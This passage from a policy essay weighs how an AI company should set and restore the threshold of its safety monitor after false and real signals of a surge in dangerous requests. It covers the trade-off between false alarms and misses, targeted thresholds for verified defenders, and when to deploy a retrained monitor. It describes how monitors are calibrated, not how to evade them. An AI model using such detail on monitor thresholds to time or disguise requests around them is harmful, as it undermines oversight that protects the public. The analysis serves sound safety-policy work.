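How long the company waits before raising the threshold again makes a large difference. Suppose that in one year the example company has two false signals and one real surge to 100 dangerous actions a day that lasts 30 days. It normally uses the strict setting, moves to the middle one after every signal, and waits for a fixed period after each false signal and after the real surge before moving back. Responding quickly avoids harm equivalent to 123,000 false alarms, because a company that responded more slowly would have missed the surge entirely.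 Each day of waiting adds the equivalent of 400 false alarms. Three waits of 30 days would add 36,000, which is far less than the harm avoided. Three waits of 100 days would add 120,000 and cancel nearly all of the benefit.

The case for a long wait is weaker still if false alarms stop people from protecting others. A blocked request might come from someone repairing a hospital's software, and the delay could leave the hospital open to attack. If one false alarm in 1,000 led to harm as bad as a miss, the longest worthwhile wait in the example would fall from about 100 days to about 43. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have only a brief period in which AI may give them an advantage. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells models to defenders, but a slow return to normal could use up much of such a period. It could also delay researchers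 who need help during a disease outbreak.

A better rule would require stronger evidence from the company before it raised a threshold, but no fixed delay. Staff could raise the threshold again as soon as the estimated number of dangerous actions fell below the agreed limit and an audit found no sign of a new method of attack. The company should also be free to start using a retrained monitor as soon as independent tests confirmed that it caught as many dangerous actions with fewer false alarms.

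The company should also lower the threshold only for the kind of request that poses the new danger. If attackers have found a way to disguise requests for malware, the company has little reason to interrupt more biologists. Verified defenders could keep their usual threshold during the emergency unless evidence suggested that attackers were using stolen accounts. Anyone left out of the verification programme would still be interrupted more often, so the review at the expiry date should consider their complaints as well as the estimate of misses.
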